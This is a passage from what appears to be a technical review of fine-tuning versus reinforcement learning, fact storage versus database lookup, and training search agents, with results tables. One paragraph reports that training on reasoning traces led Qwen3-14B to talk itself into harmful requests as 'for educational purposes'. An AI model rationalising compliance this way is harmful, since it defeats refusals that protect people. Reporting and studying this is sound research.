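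These results support the claim that SFT can match RL, but not that it can beat RL. The best SFT score is 0.6 points higher, which is about one standard error, and each figure comes from a single training run. On a second model, Qwen3-8B-Base, the two methods scored 42.6 and 42.5. More importantly, the good solutions were available only because someone had already run RL. SFT on Qwen3-14B's solutions alone gained 2.9 points, compared with 10.0 for RL. The experiment therefore shows that training with the SFT loss can teach a model what was found through RL, but it doesn't show that SFT can replace RL.

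Some of the gap may reflect answer format rather than reasoning. On MMLU-Pro, a test with up to ten options per question, the model finetuned on single solutions from Qwen3-14B scored 1.1%, far below chance, probably because it did not give answers that the scoring program could read. Without MMLU-Pro and a variant of it, the average over the remaining ten tests is 44.7 for RL, 44.5 for the best one-solution mixture, 41.7 for single solutions from Qwen3-14B and 37.5 for the original model. SFT had therefore nearly matched RL on these tests before Hou and colleagues increased the amount of data.

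Hou and colleagues think more solutions help because they include rare methods. In their theoretical analysis of a one-layer model, where each question has K valid methods, SFT learns methods in proportion to how often they appear in the data, whereas RL learns all of them because it rewards every correct method equally. On new problems that require a particular method, SFT succeeds if that method makes up at least 1/log K of the data, but succeeds at most half the time if the share is 1/K or less. When they removed solutions with rare methods from the real model's training data, the number of correct MMLU-Pro answers using those methods fell from 108 to 40. This shows that the data affects which methods a model uses, but it doesn't show that rare methods explain the higher scores.

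Stopping training early can also make it look as if SFT doesn't transfer. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) finetuned Qwen3-14B-Base on about 20,000 long mathematical traces from a larger model. After one pass through the traces, the model was much better at mathematics but had improved little elsewhere and had become worse at following instructions. After eight passes, it was better than the original model on those tests too.

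The two studies found opposite effects of repetition. With the number of training steps fixed, Ren and colleagues got better results from eight passes over 2,500 traces than from one pass over 20,000 (61.7% against 48.0% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition). Hou and colleagues got worse results from fewer solutions repeated more often. Perhaps long traces from a different model are harder to fit and so need several passes.

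### Which part of a trace carries over?

Ren and colleagues also compared training on traces with training on solutions alone. Each of their original examples had long exploratory thinking followed by a step-by-step solution. One dataset kept only the solutions. Another used traces from Countdown, a game similar to the card game above, in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The table shows percentage scores for Qwen3-14B-Base.

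| Training data | AIME 2024 (mathematics) | LiveCodeBench (programming) | GPQA-Diamond (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7 | 37.5 | 44.1 |
| Mathematics, solutions only | 17.0 | 40.3 | 48.3 |
| Mathematics, thinking and solutions | 66.0 | 55.1 | 63.3 |
| Countdown, thinking and solutions | 41.7 | 43.8 | 53.0 |

Training on traces from Countdown, a simple arithmetic game, raised the competition score by 27 points, far more than training on polished solutions to real mathematics problems did. Countdown contains almost no mathematical knowledge, so the model must have learned a way of working that carried over, such as trying an idea, checking it and going back. Some of the gain probably comes from the extra computation of writing more before answering.

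This transfer depends on the model. InternLM2.5-20B, which started out weaker at reasoning, improved only from 1.7% to 2.3% on AIME after Countdown training. The smallest Qwen3 model, with 1.7 billion parameters, gained little or got worse even when trained on the mathematical traces. The habit of persisting also had a drawback, because after training on mathematical traces Qwen3-14B more often reasoned its way into accepting harmful requests, for example by deciding that they were "for educational purposes". A detector found such reasoning in 67.3% of its responses, compared with 31.0% after training on solutions only and 6.3% before training.

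Another way to find out what traces teach is to finetune a model on altered ones. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) changed either the content of 4,618 mathematical traces or the order of their steps, then finetuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on them.

| Traces used for finetuning | Average on four mathematics tests |
|---|---|
| None | 56.7 |
| Correct traces | 66.3 |
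| Traces that end in a wrong answer | 63.1 |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0 |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7 |
| Words such as "wait" removed | 63.0 |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1 |
| All steps deleted, final solution kept | 49.5 |
| Unrelated steps inserted throughout | 44.5 |

Li and colleagues conclude that structure matters and content hardly does, but the collapse to 2.7% doesn't fit that. A short calculation suggests a better reading. If a share c of the digits is replaced by random ones from 0 to 9, then at any position

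$$P(\text{right digit}) = (1-c) + \frac{c}{10} \qquad P(\text{each wrong digit}) = \frac{c}{10}$$

With c = 0.7, the right digit appears 37% of the time and each wrong one only 7%, so the right digit remains the best prediction. With c = 1, all ten digits are equally likely, and the model learns to write numbers at random. So SFT tolerates many errors if they are spread across different wrong answers. Shuffling doesn't test structure alone either, because it puts numbers before the steps that produce them.

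Other experiments also found that models can learn from flawed traces. In the knights-and-knaves study, one wrong step per trace slowed learning and lowered accuracy. Shuffling the steps did more harm, but the model still improved in both cases. Around 70% of the solutions in Hou and colleagues' largest datasets had a wrong final answer, and adding them raised scores.

In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch to find paths through mazes, using traces that recorded each step of a standard search algorithm. In one version, they paired every maze with the trace of a different maze. Models trained on these swapped traces did about as well as models trained on correct ones, and better on unfamiliar types of maze. Even the models trained on correct traces sometimes produced an invalid trace followed by a correct path. *Position* (2025), an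 essay that discusses these experiments, suggests that a consistent pattern in the traces may matter more than their meaning. It adds that RL raised the accuracy of the swapped-trace models while their traces remained almost entirely invalid.

This result is compatible with the harm done by shuffled and inserted steps. A swapped maze trace is intact but irrelevant, so a model can learn to write it and then ignore it. The model may still benefit from the extra computation, as models did from repeated filler when recalling facts. A large pretrained model, by contrast, already uses its written steps to reach the answer, so training it to write them in a jumbled order damages that process. The maze models also had no pretraining and only half a billion parameters, so the maze result may not apply to finetuning.

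### From rules to facts

The success of answer-only training on logic puzzles probably doesn't extend to facts. Every knights-and-knaves answer is evidence about the same rule, but knowing the capital of one district doesn't help a model predict the capital of another. The PaLM experiment is consistent with this, since learning unknown facts didn't help with other unknown facts.

Errors in traces are also likely to matter more when the traces contain outside facts. A model can learn from thousands of examples that 7 × 8 is 56, and a few wrong digits won't change that. But it can't work out when a magazine was founded, so if the only trace that mentions the magazine gives the wrong year, no other example corrects it.

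Habits of reasoning are more likely to help. Finetuning on Countdown traces, which contain no science, raised Qwen3-14B's score on GPQA-Diamond by 8.9 points. On MMLU-Pro, which requires broad knowledge, its score rose from 61.8% to 65.4%. The traces can't have supplied the facts, so the model must have made better use of facts it had already learned, or presented its answers better. The first explanation fits the evidence that reasoning helps models recall stored facts.

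A model that keeps counting a king as 10 when the prompt gives 13 makes the same mistake as one that answers an open-book question from memory when the retrieved page gives a different date. Training on searches could teach a model to ignore retrieved pages if they always agreed with what the model had already memorised, because it could then lower its loss without using them.

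## Is learning to look facts up easier than learning the facts?

Training on too few facts can have a similar effect. In *Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models*, Houliston, Odonnat and colleagues (2025) trained small models to look facts up in a database, but the models memorised the facts anyway when there were few of them. They learned to query an unfamiliar database only when the training set contained about 1,000 facts or more.

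The study also compares training a model to store facts with training it to look them up, and proves a theorem about each. A later version, for a workshop at the ICLR 2026 conference, is titled *Tool use is provably more scalable than in-weight memory*.

### One fact in two formats

Each fact consists of an invented person's name, an attribute and a value, such as Kenny McRoy, birth date, 19/05/1998. Each person has a birthplace, a birth date, an address and an occupation. The training text for each fact comes in two formats.

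| Format | What follows the question "When was Kenny McRoy born?" |
|---|---|
| Answer from the weights | Kenny McRoy was born on 19/05/1998. |
| Query the database | A sentence announcing a database request; the command FIND birth_date FOR Kenny McRoy; the returned value, 19/05/1998; the same final answer. |

As with the magazine dates, the model has to recall the date in the first format but can copy it in the second. It can also copy the name from the question, so it only has to learn which command goes with which question. This lookup is much simpler than a search trajectory in *ReAct*, because one query is always enough and the database always has the answer.

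### The least a model needs to store facts

The first theorem gives a minimum size for a model that answers from its weights, and its proof is a counting argument. Each setting of the weights gives one fixed set of answers, so a model that can learn any database needs at least as many settings as there are possible databases.

If two people could each have been born in any of seven places, there are 7 × 7 = 49 possible databases of their birthplaces. A model with five bits of weights has only 32 settings, so there are at least 17 databases it cannot store, however long it trains. With six bits it has 64 settings, which could be enough.

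For N people and a model with P parameters of b bits each, the same reasoning gives

$$2^{bP} \ge \Big(\prod_{a} |V_a|\Big)^{N} \quad\text{and so}\quad P \ge \frac{N}{b}\sum_{a}\log_2 |V_a|$$

where |V<sub>a</sub>| is the number of values that attribute a can take. The experiments used these numbers of values:

| Attribute | Possible values | Bits per fact |
|---|---|---|
| Birthplace | 7 | 2.81 |
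| Birth date | 16,800 | 14.04 |
| Address | 213 | 7.73 |
| Occupation | 100 | 6.64 |
| All four | | 31.22 |

A thousand people therefore take about 31,200 bits. The theorem requires at least 1,952 parameters of 16 bits each to store them. Real models store much less per parameter. *The AI Hippocampus* (2026), a survey, cites experiments by Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li that put the capacity of a fully trained model at 2 bits per parameter. At that capacity, the same thousand people would require about 15,600 parameters.

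The theorem covers the worst case, in which the facts follow no pattern. If everyone in a database was born in Germany, a model can store all the birthplaces as one fact. Houliston and colleagues tested this by making relatives more likely to share a birthplace, address and occupation. The stronger the correlation, the fewer parameters a model needed. Birth dates are not on their list of shared attributes and account for 14 of the 31 bits, so a model would still have to store nearly half of the information even if relatives shared everything else.

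### The most a model needs to use a database

The second theorem shows that a model with at most eight layers can answer every question about a database with any number of names, if it can query that database. The number of parameters it needs depends only on the number of attributes and grows at most with the square of that number.

The proof constructs such a model by hand. Early layers recognise the attribute from the fixed wording of the question, such as "When was" and "born". The model then writes the matching command, finds where the name starts and ends in the question, and copies the name token by token. When the database returns a value, the model copies it into the answer. Copying works the same way for every name, so new names need no new parameters.

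The database still has to hold 31 bits per person, so the facts take up as much space as before, but adding or correcting one doesn't require any training. The theorem shows only that suitable weights exist, so experiments are needed to test whether training finds them.

### When do models start using the database?

Houliston and colleagues trained two-layer models from scratch, with between 2,000 and 600,000 parameters, and looked for the smallest one that could recall 95% of its training facts. For models that answered from their weights, the result was roughly

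$$\text{parameters} = 8.14 \times \text{facts} + 5{,}171$$

For 4,000 facts (1,000 people), this comes to about 37,700 parameters, more than twice the estimate based on 2 bits per parameter. An average fact contains 7.8 bits and takes 8.14 parameters to store, so these models stored about one bit per parameter.

For models with the database, the required size also rose at first, then levelled off at about 1,000 facts, or 250 people. To find out what had changed, the researchers tested these models on databases of new facts. Models trained on fewer than 1,000 facts did worse than a model that gave the same answer to every question, which would be right only about 4% of the time given the numbers of possible values. They had therefore learned almost nothing that worked on a new database. Above 1,000 facts, accuracy on new databases rose sharply and stayed high.

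The format of the training data therefore doesn't determine what a model learns. Every example in the small training sets showed a query and a returned value, and the models still memorised. These models read and write one character at a time, so with few names they could have memorised each spelling without learning to copy names. They could also have memorised the values and ignored what the database returned. In either case they would fail on questions about new people, so accuracy alone doesn't show which happened. Scoring the queries separately from the answers would show whether the errors came from copying the name or using the returned value.

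The number of facts may not be the only cause, because larger sets also meant fewer repetitions of each fact. Training could last up to 100,000 steps of 128 examples each, or 12.8 million examples in total. That allows 12,800 repetitions of each fact in a set of 1,000, but only 128 in a set of 100,000. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of more variety from that of less repetition.

The threshold of 1,000 facts also comes from tiny models trained on no other text. A pretrained model can already copy, so it would probably need fewer examples. But the same thing could happen to a large model trained many times on search trajectories that cover a narrow set of topics.

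### Teaching facts to models that already know language

The researchers then finetuned six pretrained models on between 500 and 50,000 facts. Three were SmolLM 2 models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, and three were Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion. Once a training set was large enough for the models to use the database, they learned the query format in fewer than 20 steps, regardless of the number of facts. Memorising the facts took more steps as their number grew, and 50,000 facts took thousands of steps.

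Storing facts also did more damage than learning to look them up to the models' performance on HellaSwag, a test in which a model picks the most plausible of four ways to continue a text. With 500 facts, every model trained on the database format kept at least 98% of its original score. Models that stored the facts lost more, especially the small ones, and the larger ones also declined beyond 10,000 facts.

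A rough calculation suggests that limited capacity did not cause this, though Houliston and colleagues partly attribute it to that. At 7.8 bits each, 50,000 facts take up about 390,000 bits. Even the smallest model can store 270 million bits, at 2 bits per parameter, so the new facts would fill less than 0.2% of its capacity. Their other explanation, that the weight updates for new facts disturb what the model already knew, is more likely. It also fits Kaplan and colleagues' experiments with invented places, where limited capacity didn't explain the damage either.

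The training settings may explain some of the difference between models. The learning rate, which controls the size of each weight update, was 50 times higher for the smallest SmolLM model than for the largest Llama. Self-distillation prevented most of the damage in Kaplan and colleagues' tests, so the damage isn't inevitable.

In slides for a talk about the study, Odonnat, Houliston and colleagues (2026) conclude that learning to use tools is better than memorising facts. The experiments support this for isolated facts in a reliable database, but they used a weak way of storing facts, with a single fixed wording for each question.

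### Why wording matters for stored facts

Recall in these experiments means answering a training question in its original wording. A model that can do this may still be unable to use the fact in other contexts. Allen-Zhu and Li showed this in 2024 by training models on invented biographies. The models could reliably answer questions about a person only if the training text had presented the facts in varied ways, such as through paraphrases or reordered sentences.

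Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) explain part of the reason in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*. They trained two copies of a 410-million-parameter model on the capitals of 1,000 invented countries. One copy was trained only on statements such as "The capital of A is B", and the other on the same facts in five forms, including questions and commands. Both copies then learned 1,000 new capitals from statements alone.

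Both copies could complete those statements almost perfectly. But when the prompt was a list item, "- Capital of X:", which neither had seen, the first copy gave the right capital 0.0% of the time and the second 97.7%. Training the first copy four times as long on the new facts didn't help.

The first copy had nevertheless stored the facts. When the researchers replaced the model's internal state just before the answer with the state that the statement form produces, accuracy on the list form rose from 0.0% to 96.3%. A closed-book test can therefore miss facts that finetuning has stored if it asks for them in an unfamiliar form.

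The second copy had learned a way of retrieving facts. Training on the forms with currencies instead of capitals gave 90.0% on the list form, and training with capitals matched to the wrong countries still gave 63.9%. However, the five forms raised accuracy on "X's capital is" only from 3.9% to 16.5%. Even so, recalling facts from memory is partly a skill that transfers to new facts, which weakens the contrast that *ReAct* drew between memorising facts and learning to look them up.

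### Storing facts by rewriting them

Developers can provide the variety by having a model rewrite the source documents many times. *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading* (Lin, Berges and colleagues, 2025) describes a method, Active Reading, in which the model first proposes ways to study a document, such as putting its events on a timeline or linking them to related facts. The model then applies each one separately to produce training text. In one version, the prompt also describes the kind of test to expect.

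Lin and colleagues compared this with simpler methods on Llama 3.1 8B. One test had 3,449 questions about obscure facts from Wikipedia, and the other had questions about companies' financial reports. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Training text | Wikipedia facts | Financial reports |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4 | 3.9 |
| The original documents, repeated | 15.9 | 18.4 |
| Paraphrases | 25.7 | 43.9 |
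| Generated questions and answers | 47.9 | 44.2 |
| Active Reading | 63.3 | 66.2 |
| Active Reading, told the kind of test | 66.3 | 61.5 |
| None, but with the right document in the prompt | 65.9 | 84.7 |

On Wikipedia facts, the best of the trained models answered as accurately from memory as the original model did when given the document. This is partly because the original model was poor at using it. An instruction-tuned 70-billion-parameter Llama scored 90.6% with the same documents.

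The generated questions and answers covered the test facts most completely but did worse than Active Reading. Lin and colleagues think Active Reading did better because its texts were more varied, sharing fewer phrases with one another.

Each method produced about 4 billion words of text, over a million for every question in the Wikipedia test. Recall of the original facts fell substantially when the researchers added 4 or 16 times as many documents. The errors were often near misses, such as naming an award's winner from the wrong year. Raising the learning rate 30-fold and mixing in a large share of ordinary pretraining text restored the lost accuracy.

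With those changes, Lin and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on rewritten versions of all of Wikipedia. Its score on SimpleQA, the larger set from which the Wikipedia questions came, rose from 7.3% to 23.5%, higher than the 17.1% scored by a 405-billion-parameter Llama model. That is far below the 66% the method reached when it covered only about 0.1% of Wikipedia.

The theorem's limit probably did not hold the model back. At 2 bits per parameter, the model could store about 2,700 bits for each of the 6 million articles if it stored nothing else, enough for some 340 facts of the size used by Houliston and colleagues. Getting facts into the weights in a usable form seems to be the harder problem.

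### Can stored facts compete with retrieval?

The usual alternative to storing facts is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software finds passages relevant to a question and adds them to the prompt. In *Synthetic Mixed Training*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained models on rewritten documents mixed with generated questions, then compared them with RAG on long stories, medical records and financial reports. The trained models did better in five of six comparisons, by an average of 2.6% of RAG's score. On the stories, one trained model scored 67.0% and RAG scored about 65.3%.

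With either kind of text alone, accuracy levelled off below that of RAG, so mixing the two mattered. The generated questions worked well only when their answers came with a short explanation, which is further evidence that bare answers are a weak way to teach facts. Questions about medical records even helped a model learn the stories more efficiently. Like the practice with currencies, they must have taught it something about recalling facts in general.

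The main drawback is again the amount of text needed. To match RAG on the stories, a 14-billion-parameter model needed 102 times as much generated text as original text, and a 1.7-billion-parameter model needed 813 times as much. Some of this text may be avoidable. *KItCAT* (2026) corrupts some of the input tokens during training, so the same document looks slightly different each time. This takes less compute than paraphrasing and gives part of the benefit, but combining the two methods works best.

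RAG usually searches once, while a model trained to search can read the results and search again. A model that has memorised the facts could therefore narrowly beat RAG but still lose to a model trained to search.

### What the theorems leave out

The second theorem assumes that a well-formed query always returns the right value. Real tools are less reliable, as the fruitless searches in *ReAct* showed. *Towards Practical Tool Usage for Continually Learning LLMs* (Huang, Parthasarathi and colleagues, 2024) notes that in arithmetic, a model that has mastered a calculator has mastered the task. But in the paper's language tasks, the tool was another language model that could be wrong, so even a perfect request did not guarantee a right answer.

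Models can also forget how to use a tool. Huang and colleagues taught models one tool after another. These models learned faster than models trained to answer directly, but they forgot the earlier tools. Mixing in examples from earlier tasks largely solved this problem.

Another assumption is that the question contains everything the query needs. "When was Kenny McRoy born?" includes the name and indicates the attribute. The FIND command can't answer "Which baker was born in Germany in 1998?" because it needs a name, even though the database holds all the facts. Many HotpotQA questions present a related problem, because the title to search for next appears only in the result of an earlier search.

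Sometimes the model has to supply the missing piece from memory, as it did with "United States" in the search for the High Plains. A model with no stored facts could still copy names into a command, but it would have trouble choosing between search results or noticing that one was about the wrong San Marco.

Storing facts and retrieving them also work well together. When Han and colleagues gave their trained models RAG as well, accuracy was 9.1% higher than with RAG alone. In *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 30 million to 3 billion parameters on varying amounts of text and then added retrieval. On multiple-choice questions, retrieval generally raised accuracy more for larger models and for those with more pretraining. Retrieving text from the model's own pretraining data gave 72% to 92% of the benefit of retrieving unseen text.

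These results show that stored knowledge and retrieved passages complement each other once the passages are in the prompt. They don't show that stored knowledge helps a model search, because in both studies software chose the passages and the models didn't have to write queries.

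## Does training on search trajectories carry over to new questions, tools and tasks?

A model that writes its own queries has to learn how to search as well as how to use the passages it finds. *FireAct*, the first systematic follow-up to the 2022 finetuning experiment, tested how much of this skill a model can learn from 500 search trajectories. The researchers had GPT-4 answer HotpotQA questions with a Google search tool that returned a short snippet, then finetuned smaller models on the successful attempts.

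They tested the models on 500 other HotpotQA questions and on three question sets not used in training. Bamboogle has 125 questions in the style of HotpotQA, written so that searching for the whole question doesn't give the answer. StrategyQA asks yes-or-no questions, and MMLU is multiple choice. The table shows the percentage of correct answers with the search tool.

| Test | GPT-3.5, prompted | GPT-3.5, finetuned | Llama-2-7B, prompted | Llama-2-7B, finetuned |
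|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 31.4 | 39.2 | 14.8 | 26.2 |
| HotpotQA, half of searches return nothing | 20.8 | 33.6 | – | – |
| HotpotQA, half of searches return unrelated text | 22.6 | 37.2 | – | – |
| Bamboogle | 40.8 | 44.0 | 11.2 | 35.2 |
| StrategyQA | 61.0 | – | 59.0 | 52.0 |
| MMLU | 58.6 | – | 33.2 | 34.0 |

Both models learned something that works on new questions. GPT-3.5's gain on Bamboogle is only four questions, which could be chance, but Llama's is thirty. Stored facts are unlikely to explain the gains, because GPT-3.5 reached about 35% on HotpotQA after training on 100 trajectories, which can't contain many of the facts needed to answer 500 other questions.

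The skill did not extend to other types of question. Llama's score barely changed on MMLU and fell to about chance on StrategyQA. Training also made the model dependent on the search format. The finetuned Llama scored 5.4% on MMLU when prompted to answer directly and 4.2% when prompted to reason without the tool. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so most of its responses probably contained no usable answer. The 2022 experiment did not test a search-trained model without its tool. These results come close to that test, but the format failures make it impossible to tell which facts the model had stored.

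The tests with broken searches are more encouraging. The finetuned GPT-3.5 made about two searches per question, so roughly three questions in four would have had at least one bad result. Its score fell by only 2.0 points when searches returned unrelated text and 5.6 when they returned nothing, compared with 8.8 and 10.6 for the prompted model. The researchers suggest this is because GPT-4's trajectories already included unhelpful results and sensible reactions to them. Memory may have helped too, because GPT-3.5 answers 28.0% of HotpotQA questions correctly by reasoning without a tool.

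Reasoning traces, which the *ReAct* paper had criticised as training data, were a useful addition to trajectories. Mixing 187 traces with the 500 trajectories raised GPT-3.5's HotpotQA score from 39.4% to 41.0%, but that gain is smaller than the standard error of about 2 points, and the same mixture made the CodeLlama models worse. The benefit was clearer with a larger mixture, which combined trajectories from HotpotQA, StrategyQA and MMLU with reasoning traces from the same three datasets. Compared with training on those trajectories alone, adding the traces raised GPT-3.5's score from 55.5% to 72.9% on StrategyQA and from 43.2% to 50.4% on Bamboogle, which was still absent from training. The traces also nearly doubled the number of training examples, which may explain part of the improvement.

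### Searching a different collection of documents

All of those tests used the same search engine. In *Harness-Search*, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2026) varied the documents instead. They finetuned GPT-OSS-20B on 1,132 GPT-5.5 responses to questions about the financial filings of US companies. The model worked inside software that divides a search into three roles: choosing the next action, managing the collected evidence, and deciding whether the evidence is sufficient. The same model played all three roles, and the software was the same before and after training.

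The table shows the percentage of needed documents that the model found at any point and the percentage it kept in its final set.

| Collection | Found, before | Found, after | Kept, before | Kept, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company filings, as in training | 44.7 | 59.1 | 38.0 | 46.6 |
| Generated web questions | 70.0 | 81.5 | 62.2 | 75.3 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 66.9 | 73.3 | 57.8 | 65.1 |
| LongSeal | 94.9 | 97.4 | 89.0 | 90.2 |

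Training on company filings helped with all three other collections, although LongSeal had little room for improvement. The model's final sets of documents improved more on web questions than on filings, but its ability to find documents improved most on filings. Some of what it learned about finding documents may therefore be specific to filings, while judging which documents to keep seems to transfer well.

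There was no comparison with trajectories from another source, so part of the gain could come from the model learning the software's commands. The software also made a bigger difference than the training. Before finetuning, GPT-OSS-20B kept 57.8% of the needed BrowseComp-Plus documents with this software, compared with at most 29.9% with the other search software that Wang and colleagues tested.

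A smaller study, *Trajectory Supervision for Continual Tool-Use Learning in LLMs* (B, Chatterjee and Bhatta, 2026), tested whether a model benefits from seeing earlier tool calls. It finetuned Llama 3.1 8B to predict the next call in dialogues where an assistant uses outside services. One version saw all earlier calls and their results, and the other saw the dialogue with these removed. After training on four groups of services in turn, the version with the history got 56.9% of new calls exactly right, and the other got 39.2%. Out of 440 calls, the version with the history chose the wrong service 12 times, compared with 102 for the other, but it produced more unreadable calls (101 against 45).

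We can learn little from this result about the value of trajectories as training data. The version with the history was trained on 2.32 million tokens, and the version without it on 1.86 million. More seriously, the version trained without the history also lacked it during the test. If an earlier call returned a booking number that the next call needs, the model could not guess that number however much it was trained. Giving both versions the history in the test would separate the effect of training on it from the effect of being able to read it. B and colleagues also ran each version only once.

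### What does reinforcement learning add?

*Search-R1* (2025) and *R1-Searcher* (2025) use RL instead of recorded trajectories. The model runs its own searches during training and receives a reward for correct answers. *R1-Searcher* trains on HotpotQA and a similar dataset, 2WikiMultiHopQA, and treats Musique and Bamboogle as tests outside the training domain. Like the training datasets, these consist of short factual questions that combine several facts, so they test new questions more than a new kind of task.

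Wang and colleagues tested a 32-billion-parameter version of *Search-R1* on BrowseComp-Plus, a harder test that requires longer searches, and it found 20.5% of the needed documents. GPT-OSS-20B found 23.1% without training for search, using a simple routine that rewrites the question, searches and ranks the results. In a turn-by-turn count of the evidence found, *Search-R1* had 17.5% after its first turn and 20.8% after its twelfth, and then found nothing more. The base models differ, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of search training, but an agent trained on questions that take two or three searches may never learn to keep searching.

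Agents from 2026 train on harder questions. Most begin with SFT on a stronger model's trajectories and then go through a second stage. *OffSeeker* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 33,000 trajectories, and *PrimeSeeker* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter model on about 10,000. The table shows what the second stage changed, and includes two other agents whose scores *OffSeeker* lists. BrowseComp questions describe their targets through indirect clues, BrowseComp-ZH does the same in Chinese, and GAIA contains more varied research tasks.

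| Agent | Second stage | BrowseComp | BrowseComp-ZH | GAIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepDive-9B | RL | 5.6 → 6.3 | 15.7 → 15.1 | – |
| OffSeeker-8B | Preference training | 10.6 → 12.8 | 24.2 → 26.6 | 47.6 → 51.5 |
| PrimeSeeker-30B | RL, reward for the answer only | 34.3 → 32.8 | 40.8 → 47.5 | 58.3 → 56.3 |
| PrimeSeeker-30B | RL, reward for evidence too | 34.3 → 39.2 | 40.8 → 42.3 | 58.3 → 62.1 |
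| WebSailor-V2-30B | RL | 24.4 → 35.3 | 28.3 → 44.1 | 66.0 → 74.1 |

RL after SFT has effects ranging from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 16, so it has no typical benefit. Adding more trajectories also brings diminishing returns. OffSeeker scored 19.7% on BrowseComp-ZH with 2,000 trajectories and 24.2% with 33,000.

OffSeeker's second stage needs no live searching. The model trained with SFT attempts each task several times, another model scores the attempts, and training uses pairs made up of a better trajectory, T<sup>+</sup>, and a worse one, T<sup>−</sup>. The loss for a pair is

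$$-\ln \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(T^+) - \Delta(T^-)]\big) \qquad \text{with} \qquad \Delta(T) = \ln \frac{p_\theta(T)}{p_{\text{SFT}}(T)}$$

where σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant. Δ measures how much more likely a trajectory has become since SFT, so the loss falls when the better trajectory gains more than the worse one. This method, called direct preference optimisation, raised scores on all six of the team's benchmarks, by 1.0 to 3.9 points. A trial of RL with live searches cost about $350 in search fees for 50 steps, and each step took 20 to 30 minutes.

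The two PrimeSeeker runs are the best evidence on rewards, because they started from the same SFT model and used the same questions. With a reward for correct answers only, the average over five benchmarks was 49.3%, compared with 49.1% after SFT. Hard questions make this reward uninformative. The method compares four attempts at each question, and if a model succeeds one time in ten, all four attempts fail 66% of the time. They then earn the same reward, and the model learns nothing from them. Peng and colleagues addressed this by giving credit for evidence:

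$$R = R_{\text{answer}} + \min\big(0.1\,n + 0.2\,c\,a,\; 0.5\big)$$

In this formula, n is the number of intermediate facts that an attempt established, and a is the number of facts it found directly supporting the answer. c is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A failed attempt that established three intermediate facts therefore earns 0.3. With this reward, the average rose to 52.1%. The answer-only reward still did better on BrowseComp-ZH. Some of these differences are probably noise, because there were only 200 questions per language.

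*Iris* (2026) alternates RL and SFT. After each round of RL, the developers select questions that the model solves in no more than half of its attempts, then fine-tune it on the shortest successful attempt at each that isn't trivially short. Their 35-billion-parameter agent scores 64.7% on BrowseComp, or 82.2% with software that clears the history and restarts the question whenever the context window fills up. The developers don't report scores for the separate stages, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

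All three teams generated their training questions from web pages and replaced names with descriptions, so that an agent couldn't just search for a name in the question. The PrimeSeeker and Iris teams also discarded questions that a strong model could answer without searching, which makes it harder for an agent to learn to ignore what it retrieves. Other people wrote the test questions, but BrowseComp's clues work in much the same way, and the agents have similar tools in training and testing. High BrowseComp scores are therefore mainly evidence of transfer to new questions of a familiar type.

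Live search can also let a model find the benchmark answers, which are on the web. The *Iris* developers blocked the Hugging Face pages that host them.

### Does it matter which tokens the model trains on?

The search models from 2022 apparently trained on retrieved text as well as on their own words. *FireAct* tested whether masking the loss on observations affects SFT and found no consistent effect. On plain trajectories, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 26.0% with the mask and 26.2% without it, and a 13-billion-parameter model scored 34.6% with it and 34.4% without it. When the training data also included reasoning traces or self-critiques, the mask changed scores by −5.4 to +1.8 points.

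The models trained on the 500 trajectories 30 times, which would be enough to memorise a good deal. But the snippets were often just a phrase, so they added little to the loss. Agents that read whole pages have far more text to memorise, so the result may not hold for them.

Masking has a clearer benefit in RL. In *Search-R1*, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model improved more, and trained more stably, with retrieved text masked. The way RL updates a model suggests why. In its simplest form, the update from one attempt is proportional to

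$$A \sum_{t} m_t \,\nabla_\theta \ln p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

where m is the loss mask and A is positive for attempts that scored better than expected and negative for those that scored worse. Without a mask, a failed attempt trains the model to treat the pages it retrieved as less likely text, although the pages are real and the model didn't write them. SFT never does this, because it only raises the probability of the recorded text.

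*R-Search* (2025) describes unmasked documents as adding noise to the gradient. It masks the retrieved documents but not the evidence the model writes down from them, so the model still practises extracting facts. These accuracy scores don't show whether masking also reduces memorisation.

Masking a model's mistakes has a large effect even in SFT. For *AgentRefine*, Fu, He and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o invent text-based environments and write trajectories in which a player makes errors, reads the feedback and corrects them. They finetuned Llama 3 on 8,000 examples, masking the errors, and the model then completed an average of 24.0% of tasks in five environments it hadn't trained on. The average was 13.9% when the loss included the errors, and 19.4% when the data contained no errors or corrections. Seeing errors corrected therefore helped only when the model wasn't also trained to produce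 the errors. *Iris* uses a milder version, masking up to 10% of the turns in a trajectory when another model judges them poor, but the developers don't measure its effect.

### What happens when the tools have new names?

An agent that understands its tools should still be able to use them after they are renamed. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in 16 environments in *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT*. They replaced action names with synonyms or meaningless symbols, but kept a full description of what each action does and left the tasks unchanged.

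The largest drops came in WebShop, a simulated online shop. AgentLM-14B, a Llama 2 model finetuned on trajectories that included this shop, scored 61.2 with the original names, 4.4 with synonyms and 3.1 with symbols. GPT-3.5, without that finetuning, rose from 46.0 to 56.4 with synonyms and 50.5 with symbols. GPT-5-mini handled the synonyms but fell from 36.2 to 1.3 with symbols, so the symbols must have made the task harder for some models regardless of their training.

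Gu and colleagues also finetuned four models themselves, so we can compare the models before and after training. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed in ALFWorld, a text game about household chores.

| Model | Original names | Synonyms | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
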